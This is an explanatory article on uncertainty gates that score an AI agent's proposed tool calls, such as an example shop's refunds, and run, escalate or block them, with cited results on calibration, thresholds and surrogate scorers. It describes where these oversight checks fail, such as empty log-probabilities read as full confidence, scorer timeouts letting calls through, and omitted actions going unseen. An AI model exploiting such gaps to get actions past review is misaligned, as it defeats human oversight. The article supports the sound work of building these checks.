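# Uncertainty signals as gates for AI agent tool calls and as audit evidence

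## How an uncertainty gate decides whether a tool call runs

An AI agent is a large language model connected to software that can act. The model only writes text. To issue a refund or query a database, it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a function and gives its arguments, and ordinary code then runs the function. A developer can put a gate between the request and that code. The gate is a component outside the model that lets a proposed call run, blocks it, or escalates it, which means sending it to a person or a stronger checker before it runs. An uncertainty gate decides using a number that should track how likely the call is to be right.

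Developers want such gates so that reviewers can focus on the outputs likely to contain errors. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) describes why the two simple alternatives work badly. If an agent acts on every output, all of its errors get through, and if reviewers check every output, the agent works no faster than they do.

### One refund, step by step

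An imaginary online shop has an AI support agent with one function that looks up orders and another that issues refunds. A customer writes that the shop charged her twice for order 4471 and asks for a refund of one charge. The model receives her message and a description of each function. It calls the lookup function, finds two charges of 200 dollars, and writes `issue_refund(order_id=4471, amount=200)`.

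Before any money moves, a parser checks that the text is a valid call. A malformed call fails at this step and does no harm. For that reason, Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026) excluded malformed outputs, which made up 3.4% of the total on average, from their tests of uncertainty scores in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*.

Next, a scorer gives the call a score. It may compute this from the probabilities the model assigned to the call's tokens (word fragments), from a confidence the model states in words, or from the model's internal activations. The gate compares the score with a threshold, the score at which its decision changes from execute to escalate. This shop's threshold is 0.98. If the refund call scores 0.93, it goes to a support worker, who notices that one of the two "charges" is a card authorisation that will expire on its own. With a score of 0.99, the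 refund would have gone out. Some gates also have a lower threshold and refuse any call that scores below it, without sending it to a person.

An agent without a gate still has a threshold for acting, but nobody chose it. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) notes that every tool call contains an implicit decision not to ask for help, and measures the thresholds of eight models. Each model made predictions about outcomes such as hotel cancellations or loan approvals, saw a note on how accurate a prediction of that kind tends to be, and then chose to act or escalate. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time at an accuracy of 53%, while GPT-5-nano, from the same family, did so at 91%. Telling a model about costs did not reliably fix its threshold. When the prompt to Qwen3.5-9B added that a wrong answer costs four times as much as an escalation, its share of cost-optimal decisions rose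 only from 62.0% to 63.9%. Adding extended reasoning raised it to 78.8%. These are mostly small models, and stronger ones may well do better. Even so, an operator can read and change an explicit threshold outside the model, which is not possible with one implicit in the weights.

### A probability of what?

People use uncertainty signals to estimate whether an agent needs a tool at all, whether the call it proposes is correct, or whether the whole task will succeed. A score of 0.93 means little unless we know which of these it is the probability of.

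*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a 2024 system called UALA, the Uncertainty-Aware Language Agent, which uses confidence to decide whether it needs a tool. UALA answers directly when its confidence in a direct answer clears a threshold, and uses its tools otherwise. Low confidence therefore starts a tool call in UALA but stops one at the refund gate, so a team that reuses one number for both jobs will get one of them backwards. The survey also reports that an agent's confidence about whether to call a tool and its confidence in its final answer can be off in opposite directions, in which case no single correction fixes both.

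The refund gate needs a signal of whether a proposed call is correct, meaning that it has the right function and the right arguments. Ye and colleagues count a call as correct when its parsed structure matches a reference call. They also tested requests where the right response was no call, because the only available function could not do the job. Depending on the model, 37 to 215 of 240 such requests still produced a call. When they added these calls to the pool as errors, the better scores still ranked right calls above wrong ones about as well as before. So a correctness score can catch some needless calls, if whoever labels the data marks them as wrong.

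The whole task can still fail after a correct call. The agent may issue the correct refund and then close the wrong customer's ticket. Multiplying the scores of the individual calls does not give the probability that the task succeeds, because errors at different steps depend on one another.

Uncertainty can come from the request, the model's knowledge or the data the model reads. If the customer has two recent orders and does not say which one she means, the request is ambiguous, and the remedy is to ask her. If the model has never seen the shop's rule on refunds after thirty days, the problem is missing knowledge, and the remedy is to look the rule up or hand the case over. If the order database runs an hour behind and the shop has already reversed the second charge, the model's call is a sensible response to what it read and its score may be high, but the refund is still wrong.

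Lin and colleagues treat this last kind of uncertainty as a separate category because it comes from the tool or the environment. It can't be estimated by inspecting the model, but it sometimes can be by querying again or checking a second source. A model-based score therefore covers only part of the risk. Even within that part, it combines ambiguity and ignorance into one figure, although they need different responses. A support worker who receives an escalated call marked "0.93" can see that something may be wrong but can't tell what it is.

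### Ranking, calibration and coverage

Two properties of a score matter to a gate and they are easy to confuse.

A score ranks calls well if correct calls tend to score higher than wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct call scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and perfect ranking gives 1.0.

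Scores are calibrated if they match how often the calls are correct, so that 90% of the calls that score 0.9 are right. A common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE), which groups calls by score and averages the gap between score and accuracy across the groups, so a perfect ECE is zero.

A perfectly calibrated score can still be useless for gating. Ye and colleagues give the extreme case of a model that is right half the time and whose score is always 50%. Its ECE is zero because the score matches the accuracy, but its AUROC is 0.5 because right and wrong calls get the same score. A gate that uses this score can only run every call or stop every call.

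A second score for the same model, which gets half of its calls right, could give 0.9 to half of the calls and 0.1 to the other half, with 90% of the first group and 10% of the second correct. This score is also perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.90. A gate with a threshold between 0.1 and 0.9 runs only the calls that scored 0.9, and one in ten of those is wrong.

The Brier score, the average squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), picks up both properties. It splits exactly into three terms:

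Brier score = calibration error − resolution + base-rate uncertainty

Here the calibration error uses squared gaps, and resolution measures how much accuracy varies between score values. Base-rate uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy and equals 0.25 for a model that is right half the time. The constant score has no calibration error and no resolution, so it gets 0.25. The two-valued score has a resolution of 0.16 and gets 0.09 (lower is better).

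The operator faces a trade-off between coverage and error. Coverage is the share of proposed calls that the gate runs without escalation. Error can be measured by two rates that people often confuse. The wrong-execution rate is the share of all proposed calls that are both wrong and executed. The error rate among executed calls is the wrong-execution rate divided by coverage. In the two-valued example, coverage is 50%, the wrong-execution rate is 5%, and the error rate among executed calls is 10%. An operator can make the wrong-execution rate as low as she likes by executing almost nothing, so that rate is not very informative without the coverage.

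Ye and colleagues tested eight open models of 0.5 to 12 billion parameters on real function calls. On the hardest set of requests, where the model had to pick several calls from several functions, 79% of the outputs were right. Holding back the 30% of outputs with the lowest confidence, scored from token probabilities, raised accuracy among the rest to 86%, so about one in seven of those executed was still wrong. Coverage fell from 100% to 70%, and the wrong-execution rate fell from 21% to about 10% of all requests.

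Alves and Vermeersch show that choosing a score by calibration alone can mislead badly. They compared several scores for a single 2-billion-parameter model's answers, almost all of them to questions about a given passage. Because the model is tiny and the scores were tested on answers rather than tool calls, the levels will not carry over to a modern agent, but the pattern is still of interest. The last three columns give each score's coverage when the executed answers must reach a given accuracy.

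| Score | AUROC | ECE | Coverage at 90% accuracy | at 95% | at 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on the model's internal state | 0.88 | 0.22 | 85.5% | 62.1% | 38.2% |
| Classifier on the text alone (random forest) | 0.80 | 0.30 | 73.1% | 22.7% | 4.6% |
| Average token log-probability | 0.80 | 0.11 | 71.8% | 15.4% | 8.4% |
| Separate prompt asking the model to grade the answer | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
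| Confidence stated along with the answer | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The two best-calibrated scores are useless for gating. Their values cluster near the model's overall accuracy of 81%, which keeps their expected calibration error (ECE) low, but they take only 13 and 8 distinct values across 10,705 answers, so there are few places to set a threshold. The score with the best coverage has three times their calibration error, but that error was easily reduced. Platt scaling, a standard method that fits a smooth increasing curve from scores to observed accuracy, lowered its ECE from 0.22 to 0.006. This kind of rescaling never changes the order of the answers, so it cannot fix a score that ranks them badly.

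AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, whereas a strict gate runs only the calls at the very top of the ranking. The text classifier and the token log-probability both have an AUROC of 0.80, but at 97% accuracy one allows almost twice the coverage of the other, and at 95% the other allows more. AUROC also depends on the mix of calls. Ye and colleagues note that a score can rank calls well within each type of request but less well across all types together, and a gate with a single threshold applies it to all of them.

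### Where to put the threshold

The standard answer comes from costs. Let p be the probability that the call is correct, E the cost of executing a wrong call, and C the cost of a check. Executing a correct call costs nothing, so executing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × E. Escalating costs C whatever happens. The gate should execute when

(1 − p) × E < C, which is the same as p > 1 − C/E.

For the shop, a wrong refund costs 200 dollars and a few minutes of a support worker's time cost 4. The ratio is 0.02, so the gate should let a refund run only when confidence is above 98%. At 93%, the expected loss from running it is 14 dollars, which is more than the 4 dollars for the worker's time. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that, for a perfectly calibrated score, this threshold has a lower expected cost than any other.

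This is a form of Chow's rule, which goes back to work on pattern recognition in the 1950s. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the decision depends only on whether the probability is above or below a threshold. If declining to answer counts as 0.2 of an error, the threshold is 0.8, and it makes no difference whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. The shop therefore needs good calibration around 98%, and a good average over the whole range is no substitute. This is hard to check, because a hundred calls with a true accuracy of 98% contain two errors on average and a hundred at 96% contain four. It takes several hundred labelled calls to tell the two apart with any confidence.

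Subramani, Eisner and colleagues (2025), in *MICE for CATs*, a paper on confidence estimates for tool-using agents, derive a more general version. They assign a utility to each of four outcomes: executing a right call (tp), executing a wrong one (fp), holding back a wrong one (tn) and holding back a right one (fn). Executing is worth p·tp + (1 − p)·fp, holding back is worth p·fn + (1 − p)·tn, and the two are equal at

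threshold = (tn − fp) / ((tp − fn) + (tn − fp)).

With the shop's numbers (0 for a correct refund, −200 for a wrong one, −4 for any call that goes to review), the general form gives 196/200, or 98% again. It also covers gates that have no reviewer and drop the call instead. If a correct call scores 1 and a dropped call scores 0, the threshold is 0.9 when a wrong call scores −9, 0.5 when it scores −1, and 0.1 when it scores −1/9. For a harmless lookup, the right policy may be to run even calls that are probably wrong.

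With a third option, the same logic gives two thresholds. In *CATWAY*, Derner (2026) built a gate for robot instructions that executes, asks or refuses, using a table of losses for each action in each situation. Suppose the robot is unsure whether an instruction is clear or unsafe. Executing an unsafe instruction has a loss of 20. Asking has a loss of 1 if the instruction is clear and 2 if it is unsafe, and refusing a clear instruction has a loss of 4. If p is the probability that the instruction is clear, the expected losses are 20(1 − p) for executing, p + 2(1 − p) for asking, and 4p for refusing. The robot minimizes expected loss by executing when p is above 18/19 (about 95%), refusing when p is below 40%, and asking in between. When the alternative to "clear" is "ambiguous" rather than "unsafe", the robot executes when p is above 83% and never refuses.

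In tests with three small models on written household instructions, this gate had a mean loss of 0.28 per instruction, against 0.57 to 0.83 for simpler approaches, and it executed none of the 142 unsafe test instructions. It needed eleven model generations per decision, and in new robot domains its loss was significantly lower in only half of the comparisons. Derner also found that a gate that used only the vote among ten sampled answers never executed a clear instruction for two of six model configurations. The vote was so often unanimous that it effectively gave a single score, which fell on the side of the threshold where the gate does not execute.

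### What the cost rule takes for granted

The formula assumes, among other things, that the score is a calibrated probability. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that a constant bias in the score shifts the effective threshold by the same amount, and that the expected cost rises with the size of the bias. If the shop's scores run three points too high, its 98% gate executes every call with a true probability above 95%. At that boundary, the shop accepts an expected loss of 10 dollars to save 4. Errors that vary from case to case are worse because no single shift corrects them. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. For an agent, the natural equivalent would be a threshold for each function.

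A threshold also differs from an accuracy target, because the cost rule applies to the marginal call, the one whose score is right at the threshold. With a calibrated score and a 98% threshold, the executed calls will on average be right more than 98% of the time. With an uncalibrated score, the threshold and the accuracy can differ widely. The internal-state classifier in the table above reached 95% accuracy at a threshold of 0.53 because its raw scores were far too low.

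The rule also assumes that the check finds the error. Suppose the support worker catches only a fraction d of the wrong refunds. Escalation then costs C plus the expected loss from the errors she misses, and the threshold becomes 1 − C/(d × E). If she catches half, it drops from 98% to 96%. If she approves every refund, escalation is never worth the 4 dollars. A worse reviewer therefore means the agent should act alone more often. Research on "learning to defer", which Lin and colleagues review, includes the expert's errors in the decision. The system hands over a case when its own expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus the cost of asking, which is not always where the model is least certain.

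The costs are also hard to estimate. A wrong refund of 20 dollars puts the threshold at 80% and one of 2,000 dollars puts it at 99.8%, so a single figure for all refunds is a compromise. Subramani and colleagues concede that the utilities ought to depend on the function and its arguments. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of content moderation, calculates the cost of review as the reviewers' time multiplied by their hourly wage, and the cost of an error as the projected revenue lost when customers leave. The wage is easy to look up, but the revenue projection is guesswork, and any error in it carries over to the threshold. The cost of a check also changes once the queue is longer than the staff can clear.

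Lin and colleagues' deeper objection is that a risk threshold is optimal only if the benefit of stepping in rises with the risk, which may often not be true for agents. Two calls can have the same 5% chance of being wrong when one creates a draft that anybody can delete and the other makes a bank transfer. Weighting each error by the harm it would cause accounts for this difference. It is harder to handle a case where the damage was done three steps earlier and escalating now recovers nothing. These calculations also don't determine whether the agent has permission to issue refunds.

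### From character readers to tool calls

Chow (1957) studied machines that read printed characters and could decline to identify one. He gave weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, and defined the best machine as the one with the lowest overall risk. In 1970 he worked out how the error rate falls as the rejection rate rises. Researchers later studied the same trade-off under the name selective prediction, with coverage in place of rejection, and applied it to deep neural networks from 2017 and to question answering by 2020. Researchers introduced learning to defer in 2018.

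Uncertainty gates were extended from answers to actions largely through robotics. KnowNo, a 2023 system for robots that plan with a language model, scores a list of candidate actions and keeps every candidate above a cutoff. If one action is left, the robot carries it out. If several are left, it asks a person. For example, a robot told to bring "the bowl" when two bowls are in sight should keep two candidates and ask which bowl is meant. KnowNo sets the cutoff with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses labelled examples to ensure that the kept candidates include the right action at a chosen rate, as long as future tasks resemble the examples. This replaces a hand-picked confidence level with a stated error rate, but it doesn't account for the harm a mistake would do or the burden of answering a question.

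Gates for software agents soon followed, including UALA in 2024 and the estimator of Subramani and colleagues in 2025. Chow based the threshold on the costs of errors, but this link is mostly missing from later gates. Derner compares eleven earlier gates for robots, phones and tool calls. Seven have thresholds that are not derived from error costs, four derive them only in part, and only three of the eleven act on a calibrated probability. The comparison leaves out Subramani and colleagues, who derive their threshold from utilities and train for calibrated scores, but tested the result only on three Llama models of up to 8 billion parameters and a synthetic set of API calls.

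## Token log-probabilities of a tool call

A language model writes a tool call one token at a time, and before each token it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software with access to the model can record the probability of each token the model chose, usually as a logarithm because logarithms turn products into sums. Collecting these log-probabilities takes less extra computation than any other signal a gate can read, and almost none in total, because the model already computes them to write the call.

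A token's log-probability measures how likely the model is to write that token given everything before it, but the gate needs the probability that the shop owes the customer a refund. The first indicates the second only if the model spreads its probability over several tokens in the places where it is likely to go wrong, and whether it does so has to be tested.

### From twenty tokens to one score

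Suppose the shop's refund call is 20 tokens long. The model gives 17 of them a probability close to 1. The other three are the function name at 0.9, the part of the order number that distinguishes it from another recent order at 0.8, and the amount at 0.99. With p for the probability of a token and L for the number of tokens, there are three simple ways to reduce the call to one score:

- summed score = exp(Σ log p) = 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.99 = 0.71
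- average score = exp((Σ log p) / L) = 0.71^(1/20) = 0.98
- worst-token score = the smallest p = 0.80

The summed score gives the probability that the model would write exactly this call if it sampled from its own probabilities. The average score gives a typical probability per token.

The average overstates the model's confidence in a call because many near-certain tokens outweigh the few uncertain ones. Brackets, equals signs and the later parts of a function name are nearly certain even when the model is unsure of an argument. In a 40-token call where the model is split evenly between two order numbers and certain of everything else, the summed and worst-token scores are both 0.5. The average score is 0.983, which clears the shop's threshold of 0.98, so the refund goes out even though the model gave the other order number the same probability.

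The summed score tends to understate how likely the model is to take an action. A model can often write the same call in several ways, with the arguments in a different order or another kind of quotation mark, so the probability of making a particular refund is higher than the probability of writing the call in those exact characters. Longer calls also score lower. If every token has a probability of 0.99, a 20-token call scores 0.82 and a 60-token call scores 0.55. The worst-token score avoids the length problem but ignores how many tokens are uncertain. If the lowest probability in a call is 0.8, the score is the same whether one token or three have that probability.

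### Tests on function calls

Ye and colleagues compared these scores on 1,000 requests from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a public set of requests with reference calls. The available functions could satisfy every request used. In 400 requests, the model had one function and had to call it once. The other 600 came in three groups of 200, where the model had to pick one function out of several, call one function several times, or do both. The table gives averages over their eight open models on all 1,000 requests. Semantic entropy, in the last two rows, measures disagreement among repeated samples and is explained in the section on resampling below.

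| Score | Worked refund call | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.147, mostly too low |
| Summed, meaningful tokens only | – | 0.78 | 0.091 |
| Worst token | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.075, slightly too low |
| Average | 0.98 | 0.71 | largest of the scores tested, too high |
| Semantic entropy, identical text | – | 0.72 | not a probability |
| Semantic entropy, identical parsed call | – | 0.74 | not a probability |

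An AUROC of 0.76 is well above chance but far from reliable. The calibration error here is a smoothed version of the expected calibration error. The worst-token score is the best calibrated of the simple scores, but it ranks calls less well than the sum. The choice between them again depends on whether the operator can rescale the scores afterwards, which is usually possible.

Function calls differ from ordinary prose in ways that explain most of this. The request and the function descriptions leave the model little freedom, and the average token probability was 0.97, against 0.71 when the same models answered general-knowledge questions. Since fewer than 90% of the calls were right, an average of 0.97 was bound to be overconfident. What doubt there was usually sat on fewer than five tokens. In one wrong call, a 7-billion-parameter model asked for the market value of Rodin's *The Kiss* and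 added `year=1882`, an argument the function does not have. The token `year` had a visibly lower probability than its neighbours. (A plain check of the arguments against the function's description would also have stopped this call, with no need for probabilities.)

In the same call, the model was also uncertain about which quotation mark to use after a bracket, which did not matter. Ye and colleagues therefore wrote a simple rule that keeps only the tokens that determine whether to make a call, which function and parameters to use, what values to give them, and how many calls and arguments to include. The rule drops tokens that the syntax forces. It uses only the call and needs no labels, but each output format needs its own version.

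The restriction mainly helps calibration. It cut the calibration error of the summed score from 0.147 to 0.091 on the combined set and lowered it on nine of the ten sets of requests. AUROC rose from 0.76 to 0.78, but the rise was not statistically significant, and the median difference across the eight models was zero. In the range where a gate would operate, with up to 30% of requests held back, the restricted sum achieved 44% of the error reduction possible with a perfect ranking, compared with 40% for the ordinary sum. This small gain was not tested for significance.

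The seven-point gain from holding back the least certain 30% of calls on the hardest requests was fairly typical. With the same restricted score, accuracy rose from just under 92% to 96% on the simplest requests, from 90% to 95% when the model had to choose a function, and from 84% to 90% when it had to call one function several times. The gain was about ten points when the pool also included calls made for requests that no available function could satisfy.

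These gains are useful, but they would not be enough for the refund shop. Running only the most confident tenth of the combined requests raised accuracy to about 97%, so about three in every hundred executed calls were still wrong, and the other nine-tenths of calls had to go to a person. The models are small, and a stronger agent would start from a higher accuracy, but the result shows how hard it is to get from "mostly right" to the accuracy needed when errors are serious.

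### One threshold, several kinds of call

The AUROC can be lower on a mixture of tasks than on any one of them, because it also compares calls from different tasks.

In a hypothetical test, the shop scores 100 order lookups and 100 refunds, and half of each are wrong. Correct lookups score 0.99 and wrong ones 0.95, while correct refunds score 0.90 and wrong ones 0.80. The AUROC is a perfect 1.0 within each kind of call but falls to 0.75 when the two are pooled, because every wrong lookup scores higher than every correct refund. No single threshold works well. At 0.97 the gate stops every refund, and at 0.85 it runs all 50 wrong lookups along with the correct refunds.

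This is why Ye and colleagues also tested combined sets. The summed score did about as well on the combination (AUROC 0.76) as on the separate kinds of request (0.71 to 0.77), but the average score did worse on the combination (0.71) than on any separate kind (0.72 to 0.76). This is probably because requests that need several calls produce longer outputs and more errors, and averaging removes the information in length. Length alone was close to chance within each kind, with AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.58, but reached 0.61 on the combination.

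A separate threshold for each function would avoid the problem, but each would need several hundred labelled calls, which are hard to collect for a function that runs twice a week. If the shop keeps a single threshold, it should choose and test it on calls in roughly the proportions the agent will produce, because testing on lookups alone would give little evidence of how well the threshold works for refunds.

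### Asking the model again

Another approach is to sample several answers to the same request and check whether they agree. This needs no log-probabilities, so it works with any model. Self-consistency is the share of samples that agree with the most common answer. Semantic entropy groups samples by meaning and computes the entropy of the groups, −Σ q log q, where q is each group's share or probability. If seven of ten samples refund order 4471 and three refund order 4417, self-consistency is 0.7 and the entropy, using shares, is 0.61. If all ten refund the same order, self-consistency is 1 and the entropy is 0.

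Semantic entropy did well on natural-language questions, where a model can phrase one answer in many ways and the probability of any one phrasing is a poor measure of its confidence in the answer. Tool calls can be phrased in far fewer ways, but grouping equivalent calls still matters, because `issue_refund(order_id=4471, amount=200)` is the same call if its arguments are written in the other order. Ye and colleagues found that comparing parsed calls instead of raw text raised the AUROC from 0.72 to 0.74. They also tried the original method, which uses a language model to judge whether two texts imply each other, on one model. It scored 0.60, compared with 0.75 for exact text matching.

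The difference between 0.76 for the summed score and 0.72 or 0.74 for semantic entropy is weak evidence that resampling ranks worse. Across the eight models, the gap between the summed score and the better version of semantic entropy was statistically significant only on the two sets that included requests no function could satisfy. Raising the sampling temperature from 1 to 1.5 added 0.04 to semantic entropy's result on the combined set and closed the gap. The better argument against resampling is that it took ten extra generations per request to do about as well as the summed score from the first generation.

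Repeated sampling gives a coarse estimate of a probability the model has already computed. If a model gives a call a probability of 0.99, ten independent samples will all agree about 90% of the time. At 0.999, they will all agree about 99% of the time. A gate that counts votes will usually get ten out of ten in both cases, but the log-probability distinguishes them.

Samples from stronger agents barely vary. In *Proxy Confidence*, Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026) of Amazon sampled two sizes of an unnamed, widely used commercial model five times per request. Between 94% and 96% of the resampled calls were identical, and self-consistency had an AUROC of only 0.57 to 0.62. An agent that mistakes a card authorisation for a second charge will probably make the same mistake in all five samples. Across five agents, the more often an agent's samples agreed, the worse self-consistency predicted errors,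 with a correlation of −0.96. The method still worked for two open models whose samples varied more, with AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.81. An operator can check how much her own agent's calls vary by resampling a few dozen of them.

### What commercial providers return

Anyone running an open-weight model on their own hardware can read the log-probability of every token, including those in a tool call. Users of a commercial model see only the log-probabilities that the provider chooses to return. Ye and colleagues observe that providers of the frontier models at the top of the Berkeley leaderboard tend not to disclose token probabilities.

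OpenAI discloses some log-probabilities, though apparently not for tool calls. *Create a model response*, a page of OpenAI's API reference, lists one option for requesting log-probabilities, which covers assistant messages (ordinary text). A function call is a separate kind of item. The page gives its format among the possible inputs, with fields for the function's name and arguments but none for log-probabilities.

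Even for text, access varies by model. Users in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, got log-probabilities for text from GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4, but requesting two or more alternatives per token caused server errors on most of them. Earlier GPT-5 models returned the error "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". Another user showed a working request to GPT-4.1 nano, which does not reason before answering, in *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*.

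Reasoning is the main obstacle to getting log-probabilities. Users who want them from these models set the reasoning effort to "none", which OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* gives as the default for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. GPT-5.6 defaults to medium effort, according to OpenAI's *Model guidance*. If the restriction still applies to GPT-5.6, a team that upgrades without changing the defaults will lose its log-probabilities. A team that turns reasoning off to keep them may get a worse agent.

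One workaround, though fragile, is to have the model write the call as ordinary text and let the shop's own parser turn it into an action. In a forum post titled *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer reports that both models returned an empty list of log-probabilities when he required the output to follow a fixed JSON format, which is what one would want for a tool call. A gate that sums the log-probabilities without checking for an empty list would get zero, and since exp(0) is 1, it would treat the missing signal as complete confidence and run every call.

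Even with better access, token log-probabilities may be a poor signal of uncertainty for reasoning models. If a model has already picked the order in its hidden reasoning, the tokens of the call mostly copy that choice, so their probabilities may be close to 1 whether the choice was good or bad.

### A second model as scorer

If the agent's own log-probabilities are unavailable, another model's may work instead. Zhao and colleagues run an open-weight model alongside the agent as a surrogate scorer, which they use to compute four scores. The scorer takes as input the same conversation and function descriptions, plus the agent's proposed call, and the gate uses the scorer's log-probabilities. The method involves no training, and the scorer has no access to the agent's internals.

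Teacher forcing feeds the agent's exact call to the scorer and records the probability the scorer assigns to each token, without having the scorer generate any text. The average includes only the tokens in the argument values, which leaves out most of the syntax that would inflate it.

Teacher forcing gives common values high probabilities whatever the customer asked for. Request-contrasted likelihood corrects for this by taking a value's log-probability with the full context and subtracting its log-probability with the request removed. For example, if a customer asks about order 4471 and the agent calls `get_order(order_id=4471, region="US")`, the scorer might give both values a probability of 0.90. With the request removed, "4471" drops to 0.0001 and "US" rises to 0.95. The contrast is log(0.90/0.0001) = 9.1 for the order number and log(0.90/0.95) = −0.05 for the region. The request supports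 the order number, but the region looks like a default the agent filled in.

For the yes/no verdict, the scorer is asked whether the call is correct, and the gate reads the probabilities of the tokens YES and NO. If they are 0.54 and 0.06, the verdict is 0.54/(0.54 + 0.06) = 0.90. This differs from stated confidence, where the scorer is asked for a percentage. Ye and colleagues tried a similar verdict with the agent's own model as judge, and it ranked calls worse than the summed score did, at 0.68 against 0.76.

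Tool-choice competition checks whether the scorer gives the agent's function a higher probability than a handful of similar ones.

The table shows where each of them did best, with the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen3-32B as scorer.

| Score from the surrogate | Error it catches | AUROC where it does well |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | Wrong argument values | 0.64 on nested calls (verdict: 0.59) |
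| Request-contrasted likelihood | Values the request does not support | 0.71 on Berkeley calls with risky arguments (teacher forcing: 0.55) |
| Yes/no verdict | A call or program that is wrong as a whole | 0.89 on app-control programs (agent's stated confidence: 0.79) |
| Tool-choice competition | Wrong function | 0.68 when the needed function is missing (verdict: 0.59) |

The scores also differed when Zhao and colleagues compared them, on nested calls, with the share of arguments the agent had filled in correctly. The rank correlation was 0.41 for teacher forcing and 0.02 for the verdict. When a customer had left out a required argument, the verdict scored 0.52, which is close to guessing.

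An operator rarely knows in advance which kind of error is coming, so the paper converts the verdict and teacher-forcing scores to ranks and averages them. In six test settings, this average was never more than 0.019 of AUROC below the best available score, while relying on just one of the two lost up to 0.18 or 0.17, depending on which. Averaging seems like the sensible default, with two complications. An averaged rank is not a probability, so the shop can't compare it with 98% until it has matched ranks to observed accuracy. And in some settings a high likelihood from teacher forcing indicates a wrong call, because the easy, generic call is the mistaken one. The operator then has to flip the sign, and although the scorer needs no training, she needs labelled calls of her own to learn when to do this.

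### How much the surrogate gains

The most striking result comes from 139 solutions that one commercial agent wrote for LiveCodeBench, a set of hard coding challenges. The surrogate's verdict had an AUROC of 0.825, compared with 0.598 for the agent's stated confidence. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.13 to 0.33, which excludes zero despite the small sample. But Zhao and colleagues used a large open-weight model as the scorer here, while their argument about cost depends on a cheap one. The result therefore supports having a capable second model judge code, but is much weaker evidence for running a small model beside every call.

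With the small scorer, the verdict improved only slightly on the agent's stated confidence. Pooled over five datasets and 2,439 items, its AUROC was 0.022 higher, with an interval from 0.002 to 0.043. That pool excludes the dataset with withheld arguments, where the verdict cannot detect the error. On Berkeley tasks with three other agents, the verdict only tied with stated confidence, but on single function calls the request-contrasted score beat the stated confidence of all three agents by 0.07 to 0.28. The choice of score therefore matters a good deal, and a team that installs the verdict alone may notice no difference.

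The method fails when the error is an action the agent never took. The paper's example is tau2-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations in which omissions account for most of the failures. Suppose the support agent correctly refunds a second charge but never cancels the duplicate order that caused it. The gate scores only the calls the agent makes, so it can't flag the missing cancellation. A surrogate model also doesn't help when the order database is out of date, because both models read the same stale record.

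### Stopping the call or telling the agent

Zhao and colleagues tested two uses of the score, one of which was as a gate. Running only the half of the calls with the highest scores raised accuracy from 69% to 74% on Berkeley tasks. On a set of single function calls, accuracy rose from 37% to 52%, so nearly half of the executed calls were still wrong.

Larger gains, of 22 and 30 points, come from a test in which the researchers corrupted one call per task and used the scorer to find it. Planted errors are probably easier to spot than the ones agents make on their own. The same test showed that the score helps when a reviewer can check only one call per task. Picking the call by score led to a repair 92% of the time on one dataset and 65% on another, compared with 42% and 40% for a random pick.

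Whether a tool call has to wait for the gate depends on what the gate has to prevent. A 14-billion-parameter scorer took about 0.12 to 0.16 seconds per call on a single graphics card. That size is enough for teacher forcing, though verdicts were generally better with the 32-billion-parameter model. The paper's design can hide the delay by running the scorer while the tool runs. This is fine for a database lookup, but a refund has to wait because the money may otherwise be gone before the score arrives. The design also lets the call through if the scorer times out. That keeps the agent from stalling, but a shop should block timed-out calls to any function that moves money.

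The other use of the score is as feedback: after the tool runs, the agent receives the score with the result so that it can reconsider its next step. Success rose from 40% to 52% on 193 tasks that require shell commands, and from 59.5% to 73.1% on 417 app-control tasks.

The researchers repeated both tests with random numbers to find out whether the agents were using the score or just reacting to seeing a number. On the shell tasks, random numbers gave 44%, which was not significantly better than no number, and the real score did clearly better. On the app-control tasks, random numbers gave 72.7%, practically the same as the real score, which had no predictive value there (AUROC below 0.5).

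Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to how the two kinds of task fail. A faulty program in the app-control tasks usually stops with an error message, which gives the agent more information than a score could. A faulty shell command often returns a plausible but wrong answer without an error. In published reference runs of the shell benchmark, half of the wrong steps showed no sign of an error. The real scores also varied less than the random ones, so the experiment doesn't show which property of the number helped. A team that wants to feed scores back to its agent should run the random-number test first, because without it the app-control result would have looked like the stronger success.

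## The agent's stated confidence

An operator who can't get log-probabilities can ask the agent how sure it is. This works with any model that writes text and adds only a few tokens to each call.

"Asking the agent" can mean requesting a number, requesting a yes or no and reading the probability of that answer, or waiting for the agent to report that it has finished. The table shows all three for the call `issue_refund(order_id=4471, amount=200)`.

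| Self-report | Instruction to the agent | Output | What the gate receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | Give the chance, from 0 to 100, that this call is correct | "95" | 0.95 |
| Yes/no self-check | Is this call correct? Answer YES or NO | "YES" (probability 0.84, with 0.06 for NO) | 0.84/(0.84 + 0.06) = 0.93 |
| Completion claim | Report "done" or "failed" at the end of the task | "done" | A claim of success, after the refund has gone out |

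The model writes a stated confidence such as "95" as it writes any other text, and nothing forces the number to match the probabilities the model computed while generating it. The self-check needs access to log-probabilities because it works like the surrogate's yes/no verdict, except that the agent judges itself. A completion claim includes no probability and comes too late to stop the refund, so it can only be used to decide whether to close the ticket or send it to a person.

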